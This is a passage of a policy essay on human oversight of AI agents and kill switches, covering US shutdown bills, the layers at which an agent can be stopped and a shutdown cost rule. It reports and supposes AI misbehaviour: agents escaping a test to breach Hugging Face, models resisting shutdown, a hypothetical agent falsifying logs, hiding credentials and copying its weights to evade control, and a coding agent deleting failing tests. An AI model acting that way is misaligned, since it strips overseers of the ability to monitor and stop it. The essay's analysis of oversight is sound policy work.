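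The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the campaign, more than 4,000 for each of the nine enemy missiles that Patriot engaged. Even a very rare error was therefore likely to hit a friendly aircraft eventually. The board recommended giving operators more control, but it also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because none of those missiles did any damage.

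More human control also slowed Patriot's launches. After the second shootdown, the Air Force required its own authorisation for every launch, and getting it often takes longer than the time available to stop a ballistic missile. In Hawley's view, this effectively removed Patriot from combat. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

### Can a supervisor make matters worse?

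In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on how governments should supervise algorithms. Some prohibited fully automated decisions. Others required that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, or that their involvement be meaningful. Green concluded from earlier experiments that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect.

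He argued that such rules can then do harm, because they make a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by promising that an official will check its decisions. If the algorithm later fails, the agency and the supplier can blame that official, who may have had the least power to prevent it.

In the F/A-18 case, for example, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order, because he could have stopped the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Blame doesn't always fall on the supervisor, though. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado, and US investigators concluded that its crew had followed existing procedures, as *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports.

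Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. He did not conclude that governments should remove people and let algorithms run. His argument therefore counts most against a ban that exempts any agent with a nominal supervisor. A bank could comply with such a ban by assigning someone to review 600 requests an hour, and could then blame that person for the agent's mistakes.

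### When oversight can work

The best reply to Green is that oversight can work if companies confine it to decisions that are few, slow and reversible, and test whether it works. A supervisor with few decisions to make has time to check independent evidence, such as a separate sensor. If the decisions are reversible, she doesn't have to catch every mistake beforehand. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends letting developers undo an agent's actions for this reason. But somebody still has to notice the mistake, and only 20% of the developers in that study logged or audited what their agents did.

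Giving supervisors few decisions isn't enough to make their supervision effective, as Yan's experiment showed, and it can also leave them bored for long periods. An Army general described the work of a Patriot crew as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The EU's AI Act calls for supervisors of high-risk systems to be aware of automation bias, but supervisors who are aware of it may still be unable to resist it.

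Testing can address both problems. Airports already insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage to see whether screeners notice them. A utility could likewise mix harmful proposals into the requests an engineer reviews, and use software to block them from taking effect. If she rejects all of n independent test proposals, her true miss rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Sixty successes would suggest that she misses fewer than 5% of similar proposals, and 300 would suggest fewer than 1%. The tests would also keep her in practice, although they wouldn't show how she would handle a danger that nobody had thought to include.

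Irreversible decisions are a harder case because people most want human approval for them and mistakes matter most. Approval is still useful if there is time to check the facts independently and nothing happens until someone says yes.

### Which decisions are slow enough?

| Domain | A person can give real approval | Only limits set in advance are fast enough |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | Starting a new strategy, raising an agent's limits, selling a very large holding | Placing and cancelling individual orders in a fast market |
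| Power grids | Planned switching, planned disconnection of customers, changes to relay settings | Isolating a faulty line, correcting frequency, controlling voltage during a cascade |
| Weapons | Attacking a known target, choosing where and when to release a weapon, launching a nuclear weapon | Intercepting incoming missiles |

In trading, a person can review the instructions for a large sale before it begins. The fund's sale on 6 May 2010 took 20 minutes, but someone could have asked beforehand why the algorithm ignored the price. Approving each of the thousands of orders that followed would have been pointless, which supports Breeden's doubts about requiring approval for every action. Financial firms have told the Bank of England that the human-in-the-loop model is breaking down as they use more AI (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*).

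A power grid engineer has time to approve many of an agent's slower decisions, but not its response to a sudden fall in frequency. For overloads that develop within minutes, operators would need to agree in advance what the agent may do if the engineer doesn't answer, and which safe state it should leave the grid in.

For weapons, the consequences of waiting matter as much as the time available. A ship can't ignore an incoming missile, but an army planning an attack can usually delay it or call it off. The lack of time for human approval is therefore a good reason to automate missile defence but a much weaker reason to let a drone choose whom to attack. Waiting to attack is sometimes dangerous too, because a missed target may kill a commander's own soldiers the next day, but the commander would still have time to decide whether to launch the drone, where it may search and for how long.

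## Who would hold the kill switch, and when could they use it?

Supervisors miss some harmful actions, so many people who want to restrict agents also want someone to have the power to stop one that is already running. Three bills in the US Congress would require or create that power. Neither chamber had passed any of them by early December 2026, and none would give the decision to a body independent of both the company and the government.

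| Bill | Main sponsors | Who could order a shutdown | When | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | After a serious incident | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Senator John Kennedy and Representative Tom Kean (both Republicans) | The developer | When the developer decides to | Blocked in the Senate in September |
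| FRONTIER Act | Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | The Secretary of Commerce | On finding an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Trahan is rewriting it |

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain that lawmakers have left it unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and what would justify using it. The AI Kill Switch Act is fairly precise about the first two but much vaguer about the third.

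### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would apply to only a few companies. It would cover those that operate a model, offer it to others through an online service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The computing power used to develop the model would also have to cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. According to Ted Lieu's office, the bill would not affect open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers.

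Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users or a single account, and shut it down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, would write the detailed rules within 90 days. The Secretary would have to consider including milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving its users to an earlier version.

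Four kinds of event would count as a covered incident:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down.
- The model does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The model hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
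- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning about it. That is slow for an emergency, since the attack on Hugging Face lasted six days. The Secretary could act sooner if they learned of the incident from another source.

The Secretary could order the company to slow, restrict or shut down its model after determining that an incident had occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed the order. Homeland Security would then verify compliance, by inspection if necessary, and report to Congress.

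*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from sponsor Ted Lieu's office, describes a power over AI that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill is narrower in that an incident must already have happened. But three of the four kinds of incident require no damage, so the Secretary could often step in before anyone was hurt.

The fourth kind is so broad that it could include trivial events. For example, a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended. The main safeguard is that the Secretary's order must be proportionate to the incident, and the Secretary would be the first to judge whether it is.

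### Appeals and fines

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule and no expiry date for orders, so a mistaken shutdown could last for months.

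The maximum fine would be $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million a day for other violations, such as failing to maintain a working switch. For a company that just meets the threshold of $500 million a year in revenue from its model, $20 million is about 15 times the model's daily revenue. A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year would take in more each day than the fine. The Secretary would have to give notice and offer a hearing before imposing a fine. The bill also allows the Attorney General to ask a court to compel the company, which would be more useful in a real emergency.

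### Would it have covered the Hugging Face breach?

In the opinion article *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) used OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face to argue that the country needs a kill switch. His bill would probably not have applied to that breach. The draft on his website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach and a week before OpenAI linked it to its own agents, which may explain the poor fit.

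Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) identifies two obstacles. First, an incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and this one began in a test. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the bill defines it as testing in a controlled environment. Homeland Security could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents escaped, because Hugging Face's servers were not part of such an environment. OpenAI could reply that its evaluation was still running and was at least "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

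The second obstacle, which is harder to overcome, is that the bill covers only models that companies offer to others, but an unreleased prototype carried out most of the attack. If the $500 million revenue test applies to each model separately, it would also exclude prototypes, which have no revenue, and any model in its first calendar year on sale, when its developer has the least experience of how it behaves.

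Homeland Security could fix some of this, because it would have to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology every year. It could not change the definition of an incident, so removing the exclusion for testing would take another act of Congress.

Testers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown, and companies might test less if every success counted as an incident, so there is good reason to exclude some tests. But the exclusion could end when a test affects someone who never agreed to take part.

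The FRONTIER Act comes closer to covering the breach. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's internal use of a frontier model, as well as the model's development or release, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Secretary would still have to determine that a catastrophic risk was imminent, and the theft of some data from one company might not qualify. Neither bill would have helped while the government didn't know whose agents were responsible.

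### Leaving the switch with the developer

Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the US to build a kill switch, but the company would decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Paul feared that an open-ended mandate would reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for programs that analyse prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected this as another delay. *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (Touchberry, 2026) describes the episode as Congress's latest failed attempt to advance AI legislation.

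Paul's objection is weaker against the AI Kill Switch Act, which covers few models because its cost and revenue thresholds are high. But it still applies, because a hospital's prescription software may run on one of those models.

If the decision is left with the developer, the people who know the model best can act without waiting for an official, and no government can misuse the switch to punish a company. However, OpenAI could have stopped its test in June and its on-call staff decided not to, so a law requiring it to have a switch would have changed nothing that day. Developers also lose revenue when they turn off a popular model, while other people may bear most of the harm if it stays on.

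### Prospects after the midterms

Few people expected Congress to act before the November elections. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in September, in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that the time to act had essentially run out. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators in both parties agreed. Mark Warner said Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment".

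The Democrats then won both chambers and will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lieu will also have more influence, because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November. He wants Congress to pass his bill before the new members take their seats on 3 January, when all unfinished bills lapse.

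That seems unlikely. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and the legislation tracker PolicyRisk lists cosponsors from both parties but no recorded votes. Party leaders were giving more attention to limits on AI chip exports to China, which they hoped to add to the annual defence bill.

A bill has a better chance in the new Congress, but Democrats can't pass one alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to support it. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take a two-thirds majority in each chamber, or about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators even if every Democrat voted in favour. A bill with Republican sponsors is therefore much more likely to become law. Moran, Lieu's Republican partner, also co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety that plans to investigate AI failures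 and advise Congress on how to respond.

Competing bills could make a kill switch more or less likely. In September, Semafor reported that a planned Senate bill from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it would address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Trahan may advance her new version of the FRONTIER Act without her Republican co-author, Obernolte. That would make the bill easier to strengthen but harder to pass.

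### California and the UK

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to build a kill switch that could fully shut down any model that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He has since started an initiative on AI shutdown, but his term ends in January 2027, so much will depend on his successor. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, won a seat in Congress in November.

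Congress could also override whatever California adopts. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November outline would let states keep stricter laws, and Lieu also wants federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed.

In the UK Parliament, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones have proposed amendments on shutting down AI in an emergency, but the government has rejected them. The House of Lords can add an amendment to a bill, but the House of Commons can remove it, and a government with a Commons majority usually gets its way. The proposals therefore have little chance of becoming law unless ministers change their minds.

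### The risk of abuse

Even without a kill switch law, the US government has already cut off access to AI models. In June 2026, Commerce Department export controls temporarily blocked access to Anthropic's new models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

Five Democratic senators later complained that the administration's oversight of frontier models was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Kirsten Gillibrand's office, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They belong to the opposing party, but their concern has independent support. In March a federal judge found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about its dispute with the Pentagon. An official in a similar dispute could use the AI Kill Switch Act to threaten a company's main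 product, and might find a loss-of-control scenario to justify the threat.

More safeguards against abuse usually mean a slower response, and how much slower depends on who holds the switch.

### A regulator, as in aviation

Aviation regulators can ground every aircraft of a given type, even if the manufacturer and the airlines object. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, on 10 March 2019, China grounded the plane within a day, and Britain and the EU followed on 12 March. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said on 12 March that it had no basis for a grounding, but ordered one the next day, citing evidence from the crash site and satellite data that linked the two accidents. The planes didn't carry passengers in the US again until the end of 2020.

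The FAA's most important failure came earlier, after the first crash in October 2018, when it warned pilots about the problem but let the planes keep flying. That December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency had the power and expertise to ground the planes, but it didn't do so until after a second crash had killed 157 people.

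The decision was also partly political. Boeing's chief executive called President Trump to vouch for the plane the day before the grounding, and Trump announced the grounding himself. Having many regulators provided the best protection. Each could ground the plane in its own airspace without American consent, so one hesitant agency couldn't keep it flying everywhere.

An AI regulator could work similarly, with its own engineers and a standing right to inspect models. It could also use outside auditors like those in a House proposal that Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes. Congress could try to protect the regulator's leaders from dismissal, but Trump has removed members of several US commissions who were supposed to have such protection.

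### A court or a panel with shared keys

A court is more independent than a regulator but depends on the evidence others bring to it. A judge can issue a temporary order within hours, though probably not within the minutes that matter in a market or on a grid. Few judges could tell from an agent's records whether it was out of control or merely faulty.

US foreign intelligence law offers a way to combine speed with independent review. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise surveillance immediately but must apply to a special court within seven days, and the surveillance must stop if the court refuses. A shutdown order could likewise take effect at once and lapse after a week unless a judge confirmed it. This would reverse the default in the AI Kill Switch Act, under which the order stands unless the company persuades someone to lift it.

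A panel with shared keys would divide the power among several people. For example, five people might each hold a digital key, and the company's computers would accept a shutdown command only if at least three had signed it. If there is a 90% chance of reaching each member within ten minutes, the chance of reaching at least three is 99.1%, compared with 59% for reaching all five. If each member has a 10% chance of giving in to pressure to sign an unjustified order, the chance that at least three do so is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single official.

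Those figures assume that the members act independently. If one president appointed all five, the same pressure might work on all of them, much as one fault can cause errors in every trading agent built on the same model. Instead, a company, a regulator, a court and two outside institutions could each choose one member. Even then, ten minutes might be enough to contact the members but too short for them to understand what had happened.

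No single holder suits every emergency. Regulators or company staff are better placed than a court to order a short pause, when waiting is dangerous and a mistake would do fairly little harm. A shutdown lasting months leaves plenty of time for a court to review it.

### Models or uses

All of these US proposals cover advanced or expensive models, whereas a ban on unsupervised agents in trading, power grids and weapons would cover particular uses. Many dangerous agents would fall outside the AI Kill Switch Act. The act wouldn't apply to a trading model that a hedge fund trained itself, because the fund doesn't offer the model to anyone else. A cheap model that opens circuit breakers would fall below the cost threshold. The model in a drone that recognises targets with an onboard minicomputer would probably fall below it too, and the drone needs no online service that a company could cut off.

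Newsom made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047. He objected that the bill covered the most expensive models regardless of whether people used them in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, and that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

The AI Kill Switch Act takes some account of how models are used. Its definition of a loss-of-control scenario mentions models that disobey instructions in critical infrastructure "or another high-stakes context". If a utility's agent ran on a covered model and disobeyed the utility's engineers, Homeland Security could order the developer to suspend only that utility's account. But the order would still go to the developer, which might know very little about the grid.

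A law that regulates specific uses could give the kill switch to someone closer to the danger, such as a grid operator or a stock exchange, which can already halt trading. But a switch limited to trading, grids and weapons wouldn't have applied to the agents that broke into Hugging Face either.

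## Would a kill switch stop an agent in time, and what would it break?

A company can usually stop its own agent within minutes if it knows which accounts and computers the agent uses. Stopping an agent on somebody else's machines is much harder. In either case, a sudden stop can do damage. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) reports that most experts consider AI kill switches impractical, partly because large models run in many data centres at once. This is a good reason to doubt that one switch could turn off an entire model, but it applies much less to a bank stopping one trading agent.

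### Five places to stop an agent

The times below are rough estimates. They start once someone has decided to act and knows which agent to stop.

| Layer | Who controls it | How fast it works | What else it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials and permissions | The agent's operator and the services it logs in to | Seconds to an hour | Other programs that share the same login |
| Network access | The operator's network staff or the cloud provider | Minutes, or longer with several providers | Everything else on the same connection |
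| Model service | The developer or a cloud company that hosts the model | Minutes | One customer's products, or every product that uses the model |
| Computers | The cloud provider or data centre operator | Minutes, if staff know which machines to stop | Other work on those machines |
| Electricity | The utility for grid power, the data centre for its backup supply | Seconds for grid power, but backup can last a day or more | Everything in the building |

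Blocking an agent's credentials is usually the best first step because it affects little else. A broker can cancel the digital key a trading agent uses to place orders without interrupting the fund's other systems. But some services keep accepting a cancelled login until it expires, perhaps an hour later, and the agent may have other keys that nobody knows about.

Cutting the network stops an agent from reaching anything beyond its own computer. But an agent that controls a battery from a computer on the same site can keep doing so, and engineers may no longer be able to send that computer a stop command.

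A developer can suspend one customer's account or turn off a model for everyone. A shutdown can easily reach people it wasn't aimed at. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic applied only to foreign nationals, but the company couldn't check the nationality of so many users, so its two newest models went offline worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

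Turning off the model doesn't stop programs the agent has already started. A trading program it wrote, for example, can keep placing orders. Shutting down the computers stops both the model and the program, provided someone finds all the computers. Many data centres have an emergency power-off button, meant for fires, that also disconnects the backup batteries, but it turns off every other customer's machines in the room too.

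Some developers want software to shut agents down without waiting for a person. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) reports that, since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has been working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with an AI monitor that watches other models' reasoning. This could save the hours that staff spend deciding whether an alert matters. But the monitor would need other evidence too, because written reasoning can be incomplete. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, according to NDTV Profit, so a switch shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

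### When would anyone cut the power?

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut an escaped AI system's power fast enough.

They treat power as the last of six steps, because it is the costliest and least precise. Each of the earlier steps can fail:

- **Monitoring** fails if the system hides its activity or nobody watches closely enough.
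- **Revoking credentials or disconnecting the network voluntarily** fails if the agent has accounts that no human knows about.
- **Shutting down the model** fails if copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control.
- **Shutting down the data centre** fails if its operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised. A court could order the operator to act, but that takes time.
- **Forcing other companies to disconnect the network** fails if they miss a single path. Many private companies would have to act, and the government's legal powers over them are untested, poorly suited to the task, or both.

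Colgan and colleagues illustrate this with a system that is dangerous but not powerful enough to threaten civilisation. (If civilisation were at risk, officials might ignore legal obstacles.) In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs the agent on rented space in a shared data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the model's developer no way to control the adapted agent or its computers.

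Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a full list of what it can reach. It starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees, and adapts faster than the people defending against it. It also gives the firm false logs, so monitoring shows nothing wrong.

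The scenario is hypothetical, but parts of it have precedents, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials and accounts on other services. Colgan and colleagues also rightly point out that although the monitoring, the credentials and the staff's judgment would rarely all fail at once by chance, a capable agent trying to avoid shutdown would try to make them fail together, by falsifying logs or deceiving the people who could stop it.

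Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. These include difficulty locating the agent, backup power on site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Agents are hard to locate partly because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so an agent could be in any of many smaller, less visible data centres. If the companies involved won't act voluntarily, the researchers think going to court is the realistic option, and cutting power through the grid is a weak fallback.

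They consider current policy proposals insufficient because these focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. This is slightly unfair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to build and maintain working shutdown mechanisms. But the act would be little use in the scenario, because the developer couldn't turn off the adapted agent, and a mid-sized firm probably wouldn't earn enough from its model to reach the act's $500 million threshold.

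### The data centres that kept running

Large data centres have batteries that last for minutes, and they usually also have diesel generators with enough fuel for a day or more. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, has had three such events since 2024.

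The largest was on 22 July 2026. At 7:56 a.m., a fault on a high-voltage line led data centres to switch to backup power, according to *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), prepared for PJM, the regional grid operator. The first wave of disconnections removed 2,970 megawatts of demand and raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect, according to PJM. Total demand fell by 3.8%, from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts, Utility Dive reported.

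Wharton lists similar events on 10 July 2024 and 17 February 2025. About 70 data centres switched to backup power in the first and about 40 in the second, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in alchristie's *The Tail Wagging the Dog*.

On each of these days, the data centres were protecting their equipment, and their backup systems worked as designed. Nobody was trying to shut down an AI system. But if an official had a utility cut a building's grid supply, the same systems would keep the building powered. Somebody would still have to enter the site and stop the generators, or wait for them to run out of fuel.

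Existing emergency rules for data centres would do little to stop an agent because they are meant to protect the grid. In May 2026, for example, Texas approved a 760-megawatt campus beside a gas plant on condition that it can cut its demand or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of a call from the grid operator (McEntush, 2026, *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait*). The campus can meet that condition by switching to backup, which keeps every computer running.

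Cutting off many data centres at once could also cause a blackout. Electricity supply would suddenly exceed demand, raising frequency and voltage until power stations reduced output or disconnected. PJM coped with such a loss in July 2026, but it is one of the largest grids in the world. The Texas grid operator has estimated that its system could fail if it lost more than about 2,600 megawatts of demand at once, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026). An emergency order covering several large sites would therefore need to disconnect them in stages, which would give an agent more time to move.

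### Copies, public weights and systems abroad

An agent that runs on several cloud providers is hard to stop because any surviving copy might restart the others. Suppose each provider has a 90% chance of finding and stopping the copies it hosts within an hour. If the providers succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them succeed is about 66% with four providers and 35% with ten.

How easily an agent can move depends on where its model runs. An agent that calls a developer's online model needs to copy only its instructions and notes, which takes seconds, but the developer can still cut it off. An agent that runs its own model has to copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A 500-gigabyte file takes nearly seven minutes to send at ten gigabits a second, and the agent also needs suitable computers to run the copy. After that, the developer has no way to stop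 it. Colgan and colleagues accept that a shutdown is unlikely to work on an agent that can re-establish itself faster than officials can detect it and issue an order.

Open-weight models have no central service to turn off, so authorities would have to find everyone running a copy. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point points out that AI also runs on phones and laptops, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down".

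A system abroad may also be outside a country's legal reach. The US could order an American cloud company to stop machines it runs in another country, but a foreign company could refuse. The remaining options are extreme. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three for a catastrophic threat from an AI spread around the world: setting off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet, and sending specialised AI to fight the rogue one. The first two would cut off exchanges, hospitals and utilities along with the AI, so they would make no sense against an agent that was only losing money or overloading a power line.

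Blocking an agent's access can protect a market or a grid without finding every copy of the agent. A trading agent in another country still needs a broker to reach the New York Stock Exchange, and the broker's software can reject its orders. A utility can disconnect its control network from an outside agent, even if the agent keeps running elsewhere. This doesn't work if the agent has broken in by a route that nobody has noticed, or for an autonomous drone, which carries its own computer and weapon.

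### What a stopped agent leaves behind

Turning an agent off halfway through a task can cause further harm, so its operator has to design a safe state in advance.

**Trading.** Suppose an agent buys $100 million of shares and plans to sell futures to protect the fund if the market falls. If someone stops the agent after the purchase but before the sale, a 3% fall costs the fund $3 million. Cancelling the agent's waiting orders would make this worse if they included the futures sale.

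The fund is in a safe state when the agent can't take on new risk, staff know exactly what the fund owns, and a person or a simple program can reduce the positions gradually. Selling everything at once would be unsafe, especially if twenty firms had stopped similar agents the same afternoon. To prepare, the firm needs a record of its positions that the agent can't alter, and enough cash to hold them for a few days. It could rehearse by stopping the agent without warning and timing how long staff take to work out what the fund owns, first in an exchange's test system and later with small positions in the live market.

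**Power grids.** Suppose an agent instructs a battery holding 100 megawatt-hours to supply 50 megawatts to relieve an overloaded line. If the agent is stopped and the battery keeps following that command, the battery will be empty in two hours and the line will overload again. An agent might also be stopped partway through a switching sequence, after opening one line but before closing the replacement line.

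In a safe state, relays and frequency controls keep following their fixed rules, local equipment uses cautious settings, and engineers take over the slower decisions. Software separate from the agent should finish or reverse any switching sequence the agent has begun. Engineers could practise first on a simulated storm with false readings, then run the real control room without the agent for one shift a month. If they couldn't manage a shift, that would show the utility had no safe state.

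**Weapons.** Before launch, the safe state is to hold fire. After launch, it depends on the weapon. Nobody can recall an artillery shell. A drone could disarm its warhead and fly to an empty area its commander chose beforehand, but it can't receive that order if its radio link fails. It would need fixed limits on board, such as a timer that disarms the warhead after 20 minutes. Armies will resist a rule that disarms the drone whenever it loses contact, because an enemy could then defeat it by jamming the link. A timer is less vulnerable to jamming.

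Missile defence is different because stopping an interceptor in flight may let the incoming missile hit a ship. A battery's safe state could be to finish engagements already under way and require an operator's approval for new ones. That works only if the crew know which mode the battery is in, and the Patriot officer whose order led to the loss of the F/A-18 did not foresee what the battery would do. Crews should rehearse changing modes under pressure. Engineers should also cut a drone's link at every stage of a test flight while making its recognition software fail, and check that the warhead stays disarmed.

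In a survey by the software company Kiteworks, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, according to ITPro. Kiteworks sells data security products, so it benefits from alarming results, but the figure was well above the 60% it had forecast.

A shutdown ordered by someone else could also halt well-behaved agents that use the same model. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned that work built around a model could be disrupted overnight. He and others advise companies to list which tasks depend on which models and to prepare backups for the most important tasks. A power grid's backup should not be another agent that relies on the same model.

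### When is a shutdown worth its cost?

A simple rule compares the certain cost of stopping with the harm it is likely to prevent. Let C be the cost of a shutdown, H the harm if the danger is real and nobody acts, p the probability that it is real, and e the share of the harm that a shutdown would avert. Shutting down makes sense if:

C < e·p·H

Suppose a shutdown would cost $2 billion, the possible harm is $100 billion, and acting now would avert half of it. The threshold for p is C/(eH), or 2/(0.5 × 100), which is 4%. An official should therefore order the shutdown even if there is a 95% chance that it is unnecessary. Most shutdowns under this rule could be false alarms, which would make the rule politically hard to follow.

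Delay lowers e because more of the harm has already happened. If e halves every six hours, the threshold doubles every six hours:

| Delay | Share of harm averted (e) | Probability needed to justify a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 4% |
| 6 hours | 25% | 8% |
| 12 hours | 12.5% | 16% |
| 24 hours | 3.1% | 64% |

After about 28 hours, a shutdown isn't worth its cost even if the danger is certain. The Hugging Face breach shows how e can reach zero. Andmagazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* reports that OpenAI didn't detect the intrusion until 19 July, about six days after it ended. A shutdown that day could have prevented further attacks but not the damage already done. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a related objection to the AI Kill Switch Act. He thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use the law immediately against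 a cyber intrusion, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

Waiting can still be worthwhile if it reveals whether the danger is real. Suppose p is 6%. Shutting down at once has an expected net benefit of 0.5 × 0.06 × $100 billion minus $2 billion, or $1 billion. If six hours of investigation would settle the question, the official could wait and shut down only if the danger were real. The expected net benefit would then be 0.06 × ($25 billion − $2 billion), or about $1.4 billion. If the investigation took twelve hours, the figure would fall to about $0.6 billion, and acting at once would be better.

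Pausing only the suspect agent could be better than either option. If this cost $20 million and kept e at 50% during the six-hour investigation, the expected benefit would be about $2.9 billion. This is the best argument for building switches that can stop one account or one agent, and for letting software use them automatically. Pausing one agent by mistake usually costs little, provided the agent has a safe state.

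The same rule shows how much a developer's reluctance to lose revenue could matter. If a company would bear all of the $2 billion cost but only $10 billion of the possible harm, its own threshold is 40%, ten times society's. Campaigners against superintelligence also stress this reluctance in If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just pull the plug?*

The rule is less useful when nobody can estimate the probability p, and early in an emergency any estimate may be little more than a guess. It also treats deaths as a sum of money and leaves out the possibility that a shutdown makes the danger worse. An official could use the rule in advance to decide which kinds of alert justify a pause, instead of estimating probabilities during a crisis.

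### Could attackers use the switch?

A mechanism that can turn off an important system is also a target for attackers. An opinion article, CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, calls mandatory kill switches a backdoor. It argues that as agents spread through banking, power grids and water systems, the law would build a point of failure into all of them. A hostile state could wait for a heatwave and turn off the agents that help balance the grid.

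The Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993, encrypted messages but gave the government a built-in way to read them. In 1994, the cryptographer Matt Blaze described a flaw that let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. CyberScoop incorrectly says the flaw let unauthorised people exploit that access. The example is therefore better evidence that users can evade a compulsory control than that outsiders will take it over. The article also acknowledges that the chip threatened the secrecy of messages, whereas a kill switch threatens the availability of a service.

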